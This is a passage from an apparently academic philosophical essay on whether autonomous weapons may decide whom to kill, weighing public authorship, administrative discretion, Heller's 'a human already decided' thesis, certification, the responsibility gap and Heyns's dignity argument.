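Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible, supports the same conclusion, since it requires that a legitimate authority begin the war. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) takes the usual version of this requirement from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, in which the authority must be a state that represents its citizens and that other states recognise. A rich man who raises an army to free an oppressed province lacks this authority, even if his cause is good and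 his troops behave well. Benbaji adds that a group in whose name others fight a war is entitled to veto it, which is very close to Dorfman and Harel's idea of deciding in people's name.

Combatant immunity supports all this less than it first appears to. Kutz insists that sparing Blue from punishment doesn't make what he did right. He also treats the uniform only as evidence of a soldier's tie to his state, since a gang of mercenaries could dress alike. Chehtman would give some form of immunity to foreign fighters and members of private military companies, so protection may not follow public office very closely. Immunity also concerns whom to punish, a question that doesn't arise for a drone.

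### Mercenaries

Dorfman and Harel apply to mercenaries the distinction they drew for private jailers, between conforming to an order and executing it. If a ministry orders the destruction of a bridge and a hired company destroys it on time without hurting any civilians, then on their view the company has done what the state ordered, but the state has not fought. They hold that the purpose of fighting for the polity's public good justifies force in war, and that the company's violence fails to realise that purpose.

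Many people dislike mercenaries, but few of their reasons apply to a machine. A drone that the army owns doesn't fight for profit and can't switch sides for money. The French Foreign Legion is a clearer case, because most of its soldiers are foreigners, many of whom joined for the pay or a French passport. Hardly anyone doubts that when they kill under orders, France has killed. This fits Dorfman and Harel's view, which is concerned with the practice someone belongs to rather than their motives. It also suggests that an army's own drones, which have no separate employer, might be closer to the Legion than to a hired military company.

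Another account of what is wrong with mercenaries fits machines even less well. Cordelli (2023), in *The wrong of mercenarism*, asks whether hiring mercenaries would be wrong even in a just war, with proportionate force and proper accountability. She notes that Afghanistan had almost twice as many private contractors as US soldiers in 2020. A soldier gives the state authority to decide whether he stays at his post when staying means almost certain death. Cordelli thinks a private person can't give up that authority by contract, any more than he can sell himself into slavery. Logging may be more dangerous overall, but a logger is free to leave as soon as he reasonably fears that a tree will fall on him. So either the mercenary's promise is invalid or, if he promises something weaker, the state generally ought to refuse it. His permission to use force for the state came only from that promise,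 so he loses that permission too, and the people he attacks are then subject to an arbitrary will.

Cordelli therefore concludes that the person attacked is wronged, whatever his nationality. But her argument does not support the case against autonomous weapons, because a machine has no life to sign away. She also exempts combat work that carries little or no risk of death, such as operating drones. She would reserve for public agents the jobs that require the state to compel people to stay and perhaps die, and good machines would make such jobs rarer.

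Fabre, whom Cordelli is answering, thinks mercenary service can be morally legitimate under certain conditions. By Cordelli's account, Fabre compares it to a manufacturer selling guns to people who need them for a just defence. Anyone who agrees with Fabre will care about the cause and conduct of the fighting but little about who employs the fighters, and so will hardly object to a drone that follows the rules of war just because no official chose its targets.

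### The person who is killed

Dorfman and Harel introduce their account of authority with a question a man asks Moses in Exodus: "Who made thee a prince and a judge over us?" They answer that a legitimate ruler needn't be better qualified than the people he rules, because in reality the ruler is "us". The man then asks whether Moses means to kill him too, as he killed the Egyptian. As a fellow Hebrew, the man could perhaps accept this answer about authority, but the Egyptian could not, because he was not part of any "us" for whom Moses acted.

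The farmers in the opening case are in the Egyptian's position. The officer doesn't decide in their name, or for them as a parent does for a child. If public authorship has value, it benefits citizens at home, who can regard her decision as their own.

This makes giving up accuracy for human authorship much harder to defend in war. If a country keeps a human parole board that makes a few more mistakes than an algorithm would, the people who suffer from the mistakes mostly belong to the public whose authorship the board protects, and they had some say in the arrangement. But if keeping the officer means that three more farmers die over a summer, the benefit goes to another country's voters, and it is hard to imagine those voters justifying the deaths to the farmers' widows by saying they wanted the decision to be their own.

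A defender could answer that authorship is more of a burden than a benefit. A country is responsible for the killings attributable to it, and if it kills foreigners, it should at least have to face that fact. This better describes what troubles people about killing by machine. But a farmer's family would presumably rather have him alive than have a foreign public feel properly responsible for his death. If the hope is that a public that feels responsible will start fewer wars, the argument is now about consequences and needs a different kind of evidence.

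The difficulty is smaller when the officer and the drones are equally accurate, because letting the officer decide then kills no additional farmers. Citizens may then reasonably prefer that their own official decide. So public authorship can serve as a tie-breaker in war even if it could never justify an additional foreign death.

### Police and their own citizens

The theory fits the police better. When an officer shoots a man who is threatening passers-by with a knife, she acts in the name of a public that includes the man himself. Police also owe that public protection. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the UN weapons talks, the jurist Christof Heyns told delegates that this obligation is weaker in armed conflict. The grounds for shooting also differ. In a comment in Opinio Juris' *LJIL Symposium* (2013), Kutz contrasts soldiers, whom the enemy may attack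 simply for belonging to an army, with people under criminal law, whom others may attack only when they pose a particular threat to someone's life or vital interests. Somebody has to judge that threat, and citizens have a strong claim to have their own official do it.

Even here the theory gives some odd results. If the man with the knife is a tourist, he doesn't belong to the public in whose name the police act, but few people would think it any more acceptable for software to decide whether to shoot him. A civil war raises the same problem on a larger scale. If the brigade is fighting rebels in its own country, the farmers are citizens and the theory covers them. Once the brigade crosses the border, the theory doesn't cover the farmers there, although they do the same work. Most people who feel that a machine shouldn't choose whom to kill don't seem to base that view on citizenship.

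### A duty to anyone under the state's power

The international lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in the book chapter *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, base the duty on power instead of representation. They argue that modern war is an exercise of executive power over individuals, and that whoever holds such power over a person has to exercise discretion in that person's case. Lieblich (2016) also presented the argument to a UN meeting of experts in Geneva, in the talk *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

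Lieblich starts out dissatisfied with both of the usual positions. People who look only at results can't object to a weapon that produces good ones. People who object on principle have to prefer more deaths merely because the alternative involves a machine, and they appeal to justice and due process without explaining why these ideas apply to war at all.

For a long time, the ordinary rules for public officials mostly didn't apply to soldiers in war. The Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its armies in 1863, treated citizens of the other side as part of the enemy. Kutz explains that even Rousseau, who wanted to save defeated soldiers from slavery, thought of war as a relation between states, in which individuals are enemies only by accident. Lieblich thinks this collective view of war was perhaps sustainable while comparable states fought each other. Most wars now set a state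 against an armed group, often in a place with no accountable government. The attacking state is deciding the fate of the civilians there and may be the only state able to protect them. He concludes that it has "diagonal" responsibilities, which run from a state to individuals abroad. On this view, war is a way of governing people, so the ordinary rules for officials should bind soldiers as well.

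The rule Lieblich has in mind comes from administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers. An official must consider each decision in light of what her powers are for and whom the decision affects, and she must not commit herself in advance. A housing officer who refuses every applicant with rent arrears would break this rule if she wouldn't listen to one whose arrears resulted from a bank's mistake. Lieblich justifies the rule on the grounds that looking at a person's own case shows that person respect, and that officials who can't foresee everything will decide better in the long run if they keep adjusting.

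He finds some support for this in existing law, which requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians. On his reading, commanders and their subordinates must exercise discretion from the planning of an attack until the last moment before firing. An autonomous weapon would have to exercise that discretion itself in the final stage. Lieblich says it can't, because it runs on programmed rules and lacks *metacognition*, roughly the ability to think about its own thinking. A state that launches one has therefore limited in advance its own discretion about whom to kill.

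He supports this by arguing that a state may not treat enemy civilians in ways it would never treat its own, and that European data protection law already gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. That law gives his argument some support, but it was written for such things as credit decisions, not for armies.

Lieblich also argues that the programmers' discretion isn't enough, because they exercise it when they write the software, before there is a case to consider. Programming the weapon to freeze in complex situations doesn't help, he says, because recognising that a situation is complex already takes discretion. He thinks the commander's decision to launch doesn't solve the problem either. If she can't predict what the weapon will do, she hasn't considered the people it attacks, and if she can predict it exactly, the weapon is too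 crude to apply the laws of war.

Enemy soldiers are a harder case for Lieblich's argument, because the traditional rule lets an army kill them simply for being soldiers. He replies that the moral reason for the rule is the threat soldiers pose. Even if an army may presume that threat, someone has to notice when a soldier is wounded or has surrendered. Some scholars go further and want armies to capture enemy soldiers where they can. Lieblich admits that this is not yet settled law and says only that the duty "might apply" to enemy troops.

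The argument solves the problem of the unrepresented victim, but it does so by changing the theory. The brigade owes the farmer consideration because it has power over him, whatever his nationality. The officer who considers his case still doesn't act in his name, and her own citizens no longer play any part in the explanation. Someone could therefore accept everything Lieblich says and still think that Dorfman and Harel are entirely wrong about representation.

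Part of the argument also fails if we assume that the drones make fewer mistakes. One of its reasons is instrumental, namely that decisions will be better in the long run. If long and honest trials show that the drones do better over that period, this reason favours the drones. The remaining reason, respect for the individual, is a claim about dignity and needs its own defence.

Two of the argument's factual premises are also out of date. Lieblich described weapons that follow rigid, pre-programmed rules, but a system that has learned from examples can respond to details that nobody listed beforehand. His conclusion depends on machines lacking true discretion. If a machine acquired it, his argument would let the machine decide, though citizens would be no closer to having authored the decision. He also expected states to use autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states.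 But Russia uses its V2U munition against Ukraine, a functioning state whose government is trying to protect its civilians, so the gap in protection that was supposed to make the attacker responsible for them is much narrower.

### Does every target need a fresh decision?

Taken literally, discretion "up to the last moment" requires a person to decide about each target just before the attack. Ordinary fighting doesn't meet that standard. A platoon that fires on a trench at night doesn't consider each of the thirty men in it, and nobody thinks that makes the attack unlawful. An infantryman is also expected to obey orders unless they are plainly unlawful, not to weigh the purposes of the law that empowers him. If human armies satisfy the duty at all, they must do so through the chain of command as a whole.

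Administrative law is also less demanding than the phrase suggests. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which Lieblich cites for the rule against tying one's hands, the House of Lords allowed a ministry to refuse grants under a fixed policy as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials must therefore stay open to reconsidering, but they don't have to start afresh with each case.

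For war, the equivalent would be a person who can notice that something has changed and can stop the attack in time. Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law, has published a briefing with a similar requirement, that people limit every attack in space and time so that they can recognise changed circumstances and adjust. An officer who sent the drones over a single field for ten minutes, watched the video and could still stop the attack might satisfy this without having chosen any individual target, but she would not if she sent them to search the whole district overnight.

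The right standard depends on why discretion matters. If it matters because plans go wrong, the ability to notice and stop should be enough. If it matters because each person deserves to have somebody consider his case, a veto over a group of drones does not meet the standard, and neither does the platoon's fire on the trench. Lieblich relies on both reasons, but only the second, which concerns respect, supports his strict wording. His argument therefore gives good grounds for human supervision but much weaker grounds for a separate human decision before each death.

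### Wars that nobody decided to start

The argument from representation applies more strongly to the decision to begin a war. Phillips's argument concerns weapons that stand ready in peacetime with no set objective and decide for themselves when, where and against whom to fight, rather than weapons that commanders launch once a war is under way. He imagines a system that watches armed groups around the world, correctly detects an imminent attack that diplomacy can't prevent, and strikes. It captures those it can, kills only those it must, and perhaps informs the government, which has no time to respond and couldn't have changed the system's course anyway. Everything goes as well as possible, and Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?"

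Phillips thinks it can't have been the state, because the state's will was absent. One could reply that the state authorised the system in advance to protect its interests. He answers that the system's advocates don't see it as an instrument of anyone's political will. They want it to enforce the law impartially, so it would fight in the name of justice rather than a people. This seems weak, since a parliament could vote to have the law enforced impartially. His appeal to Benbaji's veto is better, because citizens can't veto a war that is over before they hear of it, and they didn't consent to this particular war by approving the machine years earlier.

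In Benbaji's account, as Phillips presents it, the veto is valuable because a public that rejects a war is a sign that the war is unjust. This argument would fail if a system could judge better than voters whether a cause is just. Phillips finds it hard to imagine that a competent machine would have started the Iraq War. He also notes that Fabre would drop the requirement of legitimate authority and judge a war by its other features. He leaves open whether the weapons or the principle should be given up. Dorfman and Harel could go further, because they think the citizens' authorship matters even when it doesn't make a war more likely to be just.

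None of this applies directly to the opening case, because the brigade is already at war. But the distinction between starting a war and fighting one has become less clear. Phillips cites Glenn Voelz's estimate that drones carried out over 98 per cent of targeted killings away from battlefields in the decade before 2015. Voelz compares the files behind such strikes to police arrest warrants, because they concern what a particular person has done. When a state kills a man in a country where it isn't otherwise fighting, that single strike may be a new resort to force, and the case for having a representative of the citizens decide is about as strong as it ever gets in war.

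### What the law attributes to a state

The reply that the state authorised the weapon in advance borrows from the law of state responsibility, which determines when a wrong counts as a state's own. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that autonomous weapons raise no unique problem here, because a commander has to authorise their use and the state answers for what follows through the commander's responsibility. If states ever field systems that could change their own rules beyond any limits their makers set, she suggests treating them much like organs of the state, such as a ministry or an army.

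She traces most of the remaining problems to the older law. For example, it is unclear whether an honest mistake about a target, by a person or a machine, breaks the rule of distinction. A simple mechanical malfunction usually excuses the state, but a design fault it overlooked may not.

If Pacholska is right, a family whose farm the drones hit by mistake would have a state to hold responsible, at least where the mistake counts as a breach. That matters, but it doesn't make the strike the citizens' own decision. The law attributes the acts of a dictator's army to his state, though he represents nobody. It also holds a state responsible when soldiers exceed their authority and loot against orders, though the citizens' representatives never decided on the looting. These rules exist so that states can't escape liability by disowning their agents, and they work best if they apply whether or not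 anybody's judgement or consent lay behind the act. Attributability in Dorfman and Harel's sense does depend on that judgement or consent, so a lawyer can show that the state is liable for the drones' mistakes without showing who authored them.

### Legislature, commander or operator

If someone must author a killing on the citizens' behalf, it is not obvious who should. A legislature has the best claim to speak for them and can decide whether to fight and what weapons to allow, but its members know nothing about the person being targeted. The operator can see the target, but she may be twenty years old and have no more claim to represent the public than any other junior employee. The commander can take direction from politicians and is close enough to the fighting to know roughly whom an order will kill.

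Dorfman and Harel's theory doesn't clearly favour the operator. It requires a practice that politicians can correct, which is easier to find in a commander's staff than in a person alone at a screen. A legislature could debate the drones, set narrow rules for them and review their strikes every month. As with parole, though, the rules would leave individual cases to be decided, such as whether a figure with a long object on his shoulder is a fighter. The theory gives a reason for an official to decide such cases, but it is weaker than the reason for having public officials decide whether to go to war.

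Lieblich's argument, by contrast, emphasises whoever acts last, and a concern about lawyers supports the same emphasis. *Missing in Action* (Bassok, 2016) argues that as lawyers approve more operations and fewer soldiers see the battlefield directly, troops become more likely to carry out a certain kind of manifestly unlawful order. The lawyers are also public officials, and may well answer to elected ministers more directly than an infantryman does. Such an operation could therefore have sound public authorship and still lack a soldier who can look at a particular person and refuse to shoot.

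## Comparing weapons: has the person who launches the weapon already decided?

Asking which official should author a killing makes sense only if the killing is still undecided after the drones are sent. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that it has already been decided, and that critics who complain about machines deciding whom to kill have mistaken a tool for a person. In his view, the weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it before the launch, so whenever it kills, a human has decided to kill.

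Under one such rule, which Heller takes from Tim McFarland's book on the subject, the weapon fires if the camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. Nobody can list in advance everyone who will match, which Heller thinks is why these weapons seem to have a will of their own. In his view, an officer who launches one still gets what she intended, even if she couldn't have predicted the particular target. If he is right, somebody authors the killings in the opening case, though it isn't obvious whether that is the officer who sent the drones, the people who wrote the software, or all of them.

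### Torpedoes, mines and artillery

Heller's evidence is that armed forces have attacked classes of target, and even mere places, for decades with little ethical objection.

The Mark 46, in service since the early 1960s, is a torpedo that homes in on sound. When sonar picks up a contact, a helicopter can drop the torpedo, which then pursues any submarine in range, even if it isn't the one sonar detected. If it hits a different submarine, the helicopter crew have killed people they didn't know were there. Still, few would deny that they meant to sink an enemy submarine in that place at that time. An attack can evidently still be intentional when the weapon hits a different target, if the reasons for attacking both targets are the same. The example is less useful for judging weapons launched with no particular target in mind, because the crew had a contact.

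The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from the Cold War, could tell friendly submarines from enemy ones by their sound. Once active, it would fire a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range. The crew that laid it had not detected a target, and some of the submarines it might attack could still have been in port. This is the closest of Heller's comparisons, but partly because the CAPTOR is itself an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. It shows that navies accepted one such weapon, in deep water, against a kind of vessel that is nearly always a lawful target in wartime. The crew had little to judge about any particular submarine, since being a Soviet submarine was the only reason to attack it.

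In reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot at a place where they suspect the enemy is hiding, to make him move or shoot back. They may not know whether anyone is there. If they shoot at a hedge, they are aiming at whoever is behind it too, but they are watching the hedge and can stop if a family runs out.

Barrage fire fills an area or volume of space instead of aiming at a particular target. Heller says that troops who use such tactics presume that anyone they hit there is a legitimate target. That presumption is a severe judgement, because a commander who shells a wood must be prepared to say that everyone in it may be killed. An autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, sorts people into those to kill and those to spare. Its user needs to judge only that whoever passes a test may be killed, and the software then applies the test. This sorting could make the weapon more accurate than a barrage,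 but it also makes the barrage a poor precedent for it. Barrage fire, the crudest weapon on Heller's list, may also have the clearest human author, but that is little reason to prefer it.

Long use is some evidence that people don't demand a separate decision about every target. It is weaker evidence than Heller suggests, because people can tolerate a practice without thinking about it, and they sometimes change their minds. Anti-personnel mines were once ordinary equipment, but a 1997 treaty prohibited them, though mainly because they harmed civilians.

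### How closely intent must follow the attack

Heller makes these comparisons in reply to an argument in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). In a passage Heller quotes, the ICRC describes a commander who orders an immediate attack on a specific armoured vehicle at a particular street corner. The user of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, knows only that it will attack vehicles that fit a technical signature, somewhere in an area measured in square kilometres, at some time in the next minutes or hours. The ICRC says it can be argued that this user does not apply their intent to each specific attack.

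Heller refutes this as a strict requirement by pointing out that it would rule out the Mark 46 and a good deal of artillery. But the ICRC's own conclusion was looser, asking for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack. In a blog post about the same meeting, the ICRC accepted that this doesn't necessarily exclude autonomy, and proposed limits on the weapon's task, targets, area and duration. A torpedo that a crew drops on a sonar contact would probably stay within those limits. The ICRC was most concerned about weapons that target people directly, whereas the Mark 46 and the CAPTOR target vessels, though these have people inside.

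The ICRC and Heller still disagree, because the ICRC denied that it is enough for humans to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon, which is roughly what Heller thinks is enough. However, the ICRC did not say how close a connection must be to be sufficient.

Heller also has some support from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow concedes that the officer who releases one may stand in the right relation to the people it kills. He starts from Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, we must aim at him as a subject. Sparrow allows that, although nobody seems to do this when a machine picks the target, we might equally regard the robot as a tool with which the officer tries to kill "an indeterminate other". An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000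 kilometres away is unlikely to know who is there, and when a mine is laid, there is no fact yet about who the victim will be. If people who use missiles and mines can respect those they kill in Nagel's sense, Sparrow sees no clear reason why an officer who uses an autonomous weapon could not. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), goes further and calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

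Heller overstates Sparrow's concession when he writes that Sparrow "admits as much." Sparrow grants only that not knowing the victim's identity doesn't rule out a relation between killer and killed. He adds that the more a weapon's promoters praise its ability to make complex decisions without an operator, the harder it is to believe that it connects the two directly enough. He also thinks that any such relation may be disrespectful. And a person can have a relation to somebody without having judged that person's case. A host who announces that anyone hungry may come to dinner has a relation to each guest who comes, without having chosen any of them.

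### The Harvard symposium

The Harvard National Security Journal published Heller's article and later held an online symposium on it. Schwarz and Renic, who study the ethics of war and oppose autonomous weapons, agree with him that machines don't decide as people do. But they object that the machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement, whatever we call what it does. They ask whether programming a system, when nobody can know exactly what it will attack, is the same as deciding to kill in the moment.

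They also reject his comparisons. They argue that the Mark 46 and the CAPTOR have far less autonomy than weapons that will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters. Reconnaissance by fire involves a person who understands what it means to kill someone, even if he doesn't know whom he is killing.

Schwarz and Renic don't say how much autonomy would be too much, so their point about the torpedo and the mine is hard to apply. Their point about reconnaissance by fire needs some revision, because the officer who launches an autonomous weapon also understands what killing means. But the soldiers firing at the hedge have a chance to see who comes out, which she may not have.

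Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that Schwarz and Renic never explain why human agency in each killing would keep war from becoming more barbaric. He argues from consequences that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers, and that the state wanting to use it must show this. He expects weapons to meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. He doesn't return to the torpedo, the mine or the artillery.

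That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks human decisions restrain violence. It doesn't apply to someone who values human authorship apart from its effects, because that person never claimed authorship makes war gentler. In his original article, Heller says there is no way to rebut such views, and that people either accept the premises or reject them.

His consequentialism also means that he hardly needs his claim that a human has already decided. If only results matter, he could admit that nobody decides on the particular killing and still recommend the weapons. The claim matters to people who think that a human should decide, and it will satisfy them only if it is true of the particular killing as well as of the launch.

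### From one vehicle to a whole city

Suppose the officer can use the same drone in three ways. She can send it now against a tank she has picked out beside a grain store. She can send it to attack any armoured vehicle in one square kilometre for the next ten minutes. Or she can send it to attack any fighter in a city for a month.

An operator who sees a tank beside a grain store and sends a drone to attack it is an easy case. She has decided to attack that tank, and if somebody asks her why, she can say what she saw.

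When she sends the drone over the square kilometre, she doesn't know which vehicles it will find. Suppose, though, that she has watched the area all morning and knows that an enemy company is crossing it and that nobody else there has armoured vehicles. She has then already reached a view about every vehicle the drone could attack. If someone showed her one of them just before impact, she would have nothing left to decide, unless the crew were climbing out with their hands up. The drone's software determines little more than the order and timing of the strikes. This is close to the torpedo case, and it seems right to call her the author of each strike.

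But that depends on how well she knows the area. If an armoured ambulance drives in after eight minutes and she never considered that one might, the drone may destroy it because it fits the profile, and nobody will have decided to attack an ambulance. If she extends the ten minutes to a week, what she learned in the morning gradually goes out of date.

On the nineteenth day in the city, a man comes out of a bakery with a rifle. He could be an enemy fighter, a deserter on his way home, or the baker's brother guarding the flour. The officer's instruction to attack fighters doesn't settle whether he is one. The software calculates a 96 per cent probability that he is, and the drone fires. The officer can explain why she wanted fighters attacked, but not why this man counted as a fighter. The programmers can't explain that either, because they knew nothing about this encounter.

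A person is no longer the author of a particular killing when applying their instruction requires a further judgement that no person makes. The size of the area and the length of time matter mostly because they can expose the weapon to circumstances that nobody considered. A CAPTOR mine that sits on the seabed for months may require less further judgement than an order to attack fighters in one street for ten minutes.

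Whoever set the threshold at 95 per cent made a real decision about how many mistakes to accept. If the probabilities are accurate, about one in twenty of the people who only just match will be the wrong people, and whoever set the threshold ought to be able to defend that. But the decision would have been the same if the man had stayed in the bakery.

Human armies combine a general's decision about whom to fight with a soldier's decision about the person in front of him. A general who orders troops to clear a city of fighters doesn't judge the man at the bakery, but a soldier does, however badly and quickly. Heller is right that an autonomous weapon leaves the general's decision in place, but it removes the soldier's. The general's decision can't replace the soldier's unless the order was specific enough to settle the case. Similarly, a parliament that adopts a parole algorithm authors the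 results only to the extent that its rule determines them.

### Weapons that learn

Heller's argument works best when people write the targeting rule themselves, but nobody writes the rule in a system that learns from examples. Engineers choose the examples and decide what counts as success, other people label the images, and training produces the numbers the system uses to distinguish fighters from civilians. Bo, another contributor to the symposium, describes control as spread across programmers, data labellers and users. She notes that targeting software can classify someone as a combatant partly because he regularly changes his phone number. A worker who labels thousands of pictures has influenced who will die, but it would be odd to say that she decided to kill anyone.

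Heller replies, again following McFarland, that a machine that develops its own responses still follows its programming, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the result. This shows that the machine has no will of its own, but a person still may not have decided everything it does, just as nobody decides how dice land.

The timing of the learning matters. If engineers finish training the system before launch and then freeze it, the officer can find out through trials how it behaves and rely on it over the square kilometre much as a helicopter crew relies on a torpedo. If the system keeps learning during the month in the city, by the nineteenth day it may be applying a rule that nobody has tested. The ICRC warned in 2018 that machine learning makes autonomous weapons even less predictable. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that under some restricted conditions this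 unpredictability need not rule out even self-learning weapons.

That may be so, but a predictable weapon can still kill someone nobody has judged. An insurer can predict quite well how many houses will burn down next year without deciding which ones. Even if engineers had written the rule for identifying fighters by hand, nobody would have judged the man at the bakery.

Machine learning matters mainly because it makes broad instructions usable. A rule for recognising a fighter is very hard to write down, so engineers designed older weapons to look for things like submarines and radars, which give off a distinctive signal. Once engineers can train a system to pick out fighters, an officer can launch it with an instruction that leaves most of the judging still to be done.

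### The responsibility gap

Nine years before his concession, Sparrow treated the unpredictability of learning machines as a problem of blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an AI system, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

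In the argument from the *responsibility gap*, Sparrow says that we can't justly hold the programmers, the officer who ordered the mission or the machine responsible. The more an action originates in the machine, the less it belongs to the people who built or sent the machine. Yet it is hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. He also thinks that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

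He has since retreated somewhat. In 2016 he suspected that the argument depends on a more demanding kind of autonomy than the one he was then discussing, and that some planned weapons will have no agency and will simply transmit their users' intentions. In 2007 he had suggested that when an army uses anti-personnel mines, nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed, but in 2016 he used mines to help argue that a user might stand in the right relation to an unknown victim.

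Heller responds to the gap by comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers, who also leave gaps. War crimes require intent, knowledge or sometimes recklessness, so a soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank has not committed one. Autonomous weapons are worse, he argues, only if they leave more gaps of this kind. He also thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to find a culprit. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known that it could make this mistake, but if the programmer knew, a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. An officer who keeps using a weapon after it has misbehaved can hardly plead ignorance. Prosecutors may even be able to hold the commander responsible without naming the culprits, since the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal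 held in the Orić case that it was enough to show that they belonged to a unit under his control.

Bo agrees that there is already a gap in human warfare but doesn't think we should accept it as inevitable. She thinks armies too often say "mistake" when the whole system for choosing targets has failed. She also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. As automated systems took over more of the flying, people kept holding pilots responsible for accidents. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* proposes collective responsibility instead.

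All of these replies could be right without showing that anyone decided on the killing. The programmer who knew about the uniforms may deserve prison, but he never formed any view about those policemen. Heller also describes a soldier who shoots a small child because he mistakes her stuffed animal for a grenade. Heller thinks the soldier is not guilty of a war crime, but the soldier certainly decided to shoot. So a court's verdict on blame doesn't establish whether anyone decided on the killing. Sharing the responsibility among twenty people doesn't establish that someone decided either, if none of them judged the victim's case.

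Under Sparrow's original requirement, grieving relatives are entitled to know both who is responsible for the death and what that person's reasons were. A good enough system of accountability could tell the family of the man at the bakery who was responsible and why the officer launched the drone, but the officer's reasons were not about that man.

### Certifying the weapon before use

Heller doesn't think having a person control each strike is the answer. He argues that operators tend to trust a machine too much or too little, and that no one could keep up with a fast-moving swarm. He prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from M.L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. Her *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) contrasts certification with meaningful human control, which she regards as an illusion.

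Certification has two parts. People choose a lawful target, or a group or class of targets, and make sure the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They do both beforehand, when nobody is shooting at them and they have time to argue with one another, so Heller expects them to think more slowly and deliberately than anyone can in combat and to make fewer errors.

Certification is probably a good way to improve accuracy, and it makes somebody answerable for how the weapon generally performs. It may even suit public authorship better than an operator's approval does, because ministers can supervise a certification office and legislators can question its staff. But certifiers can deliberate calmly because they decide before the facts of a particular attack are known. They may reason better than a frightened soldier outside the bakery, but unlike him, they can't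 see the man. They approve the weapon's general performance without deciding on any particular attack, much as a driving examiner who passes a candidate doesn't decide which turns she will later make.

How much this matters depends on the instruction. Over the square kilometre, the officer has already judged that every armoured vehicle may be attacked, and she relies on certification for the one thing she can't check herself, whether the drone will keep to armoured vehicles. In the city, certification gives her the drone's error rate in identifying fighters, which is far from enough for her to form a view about one particular man. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military affairs website Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input in earlier phases can't substitute for control while the weapon is in use. That seems too strict for the square kilometre but right for the city.

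Certifying a weapon's accuracy also raises a practical problem because, as Bo points out, an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in new circumstances. Heller answers that the same is true of soldiers, since no army can train them for everything or expose them to a realistic fear of death. This is a reasonable answer about accuracy, but if a weapon keeps learning after it is certified, somebody will have to keep recertifying it, or the certificate will soon be out of date.

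The trials in the opening case are much like a certificate. They give the officer good reason to expect fewer wrongful deaths when she sends the drones to search among the farms, but she still hasn't judged any of the people the drones will find.

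## Moral philosophy: is the person killed owed a human judgement?

If the software correctly classified the man who came out of the bakery with a rifle, a careful soldier would have shot him too. So if he was wronged, the wrong must lie in something other than the result. Dorfman and Harel would attribute it to the killer's lack of public office, but most moral philosophers who have looked for such a wrong explain it differently. Some think that people have a claim, simply as people, to have another person decide whether to kill them. Others think that killing requires a kind of judgement machines don't have. If either view is right, it protects foreigners as much as citizens, which public authorship could not do.

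### Deciding afresh

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions when he reported on autonomous weapons in 2013. Stop Killer Robots' *In Memoriam Christof Heyns* credits him with first bringing them to formal international attention. Heyns thought killing so grave that a human being should decide "afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. He developed the argument in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), and Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, quotes several of its main passages. It runs roughly as follows:

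1. Human dignity protects people against arbitrary killing.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless somebody has thought about the particular case and concluded that force is really necessary.
3. Only someone who understands the importance of a life can do that.
4. Some humans lack this understanding, but machines by their nature can never have it.
5. Killing by machine is therefore arbitrary, however accurate the machine is.

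Ordinarily a killing is arbitrary when there is no good reason for it, as when a guard shoots a prisoner out of boredom. But there may be an excellent reason to kill an enemy machine-gunner, whether a person or a machine selects him. Heyns needs a different sense of the word, in which a killing is arbitrary if nobody considered the reason. People can reasonably object to arbitrariness of this kind. If a lecturer marked essays at random and every student happened to get the right mark, the students could still complain that nobody had read their work. They would have less to complain about if he used software whose marks had matched those of careful markers for years, and some probably wouldn't complain at all.

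Like Lieblich's duty of discretion, the second premise fits ordinary fighting badly, which may be why Heyns asks for a decision about the particular case only "as far as possible". Heller mentions B-52 crews bombing from 25,000 feet, gunners who fire back at whatever artillery their radar has located, and drone pilots carrying out signature strikes, which kill men who fit a pattern of terrorist activity but whose names nobody knows. He also cites the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who observed that conventional acts of war might have all the features that make autonomous weapons seem to threaten dignity.

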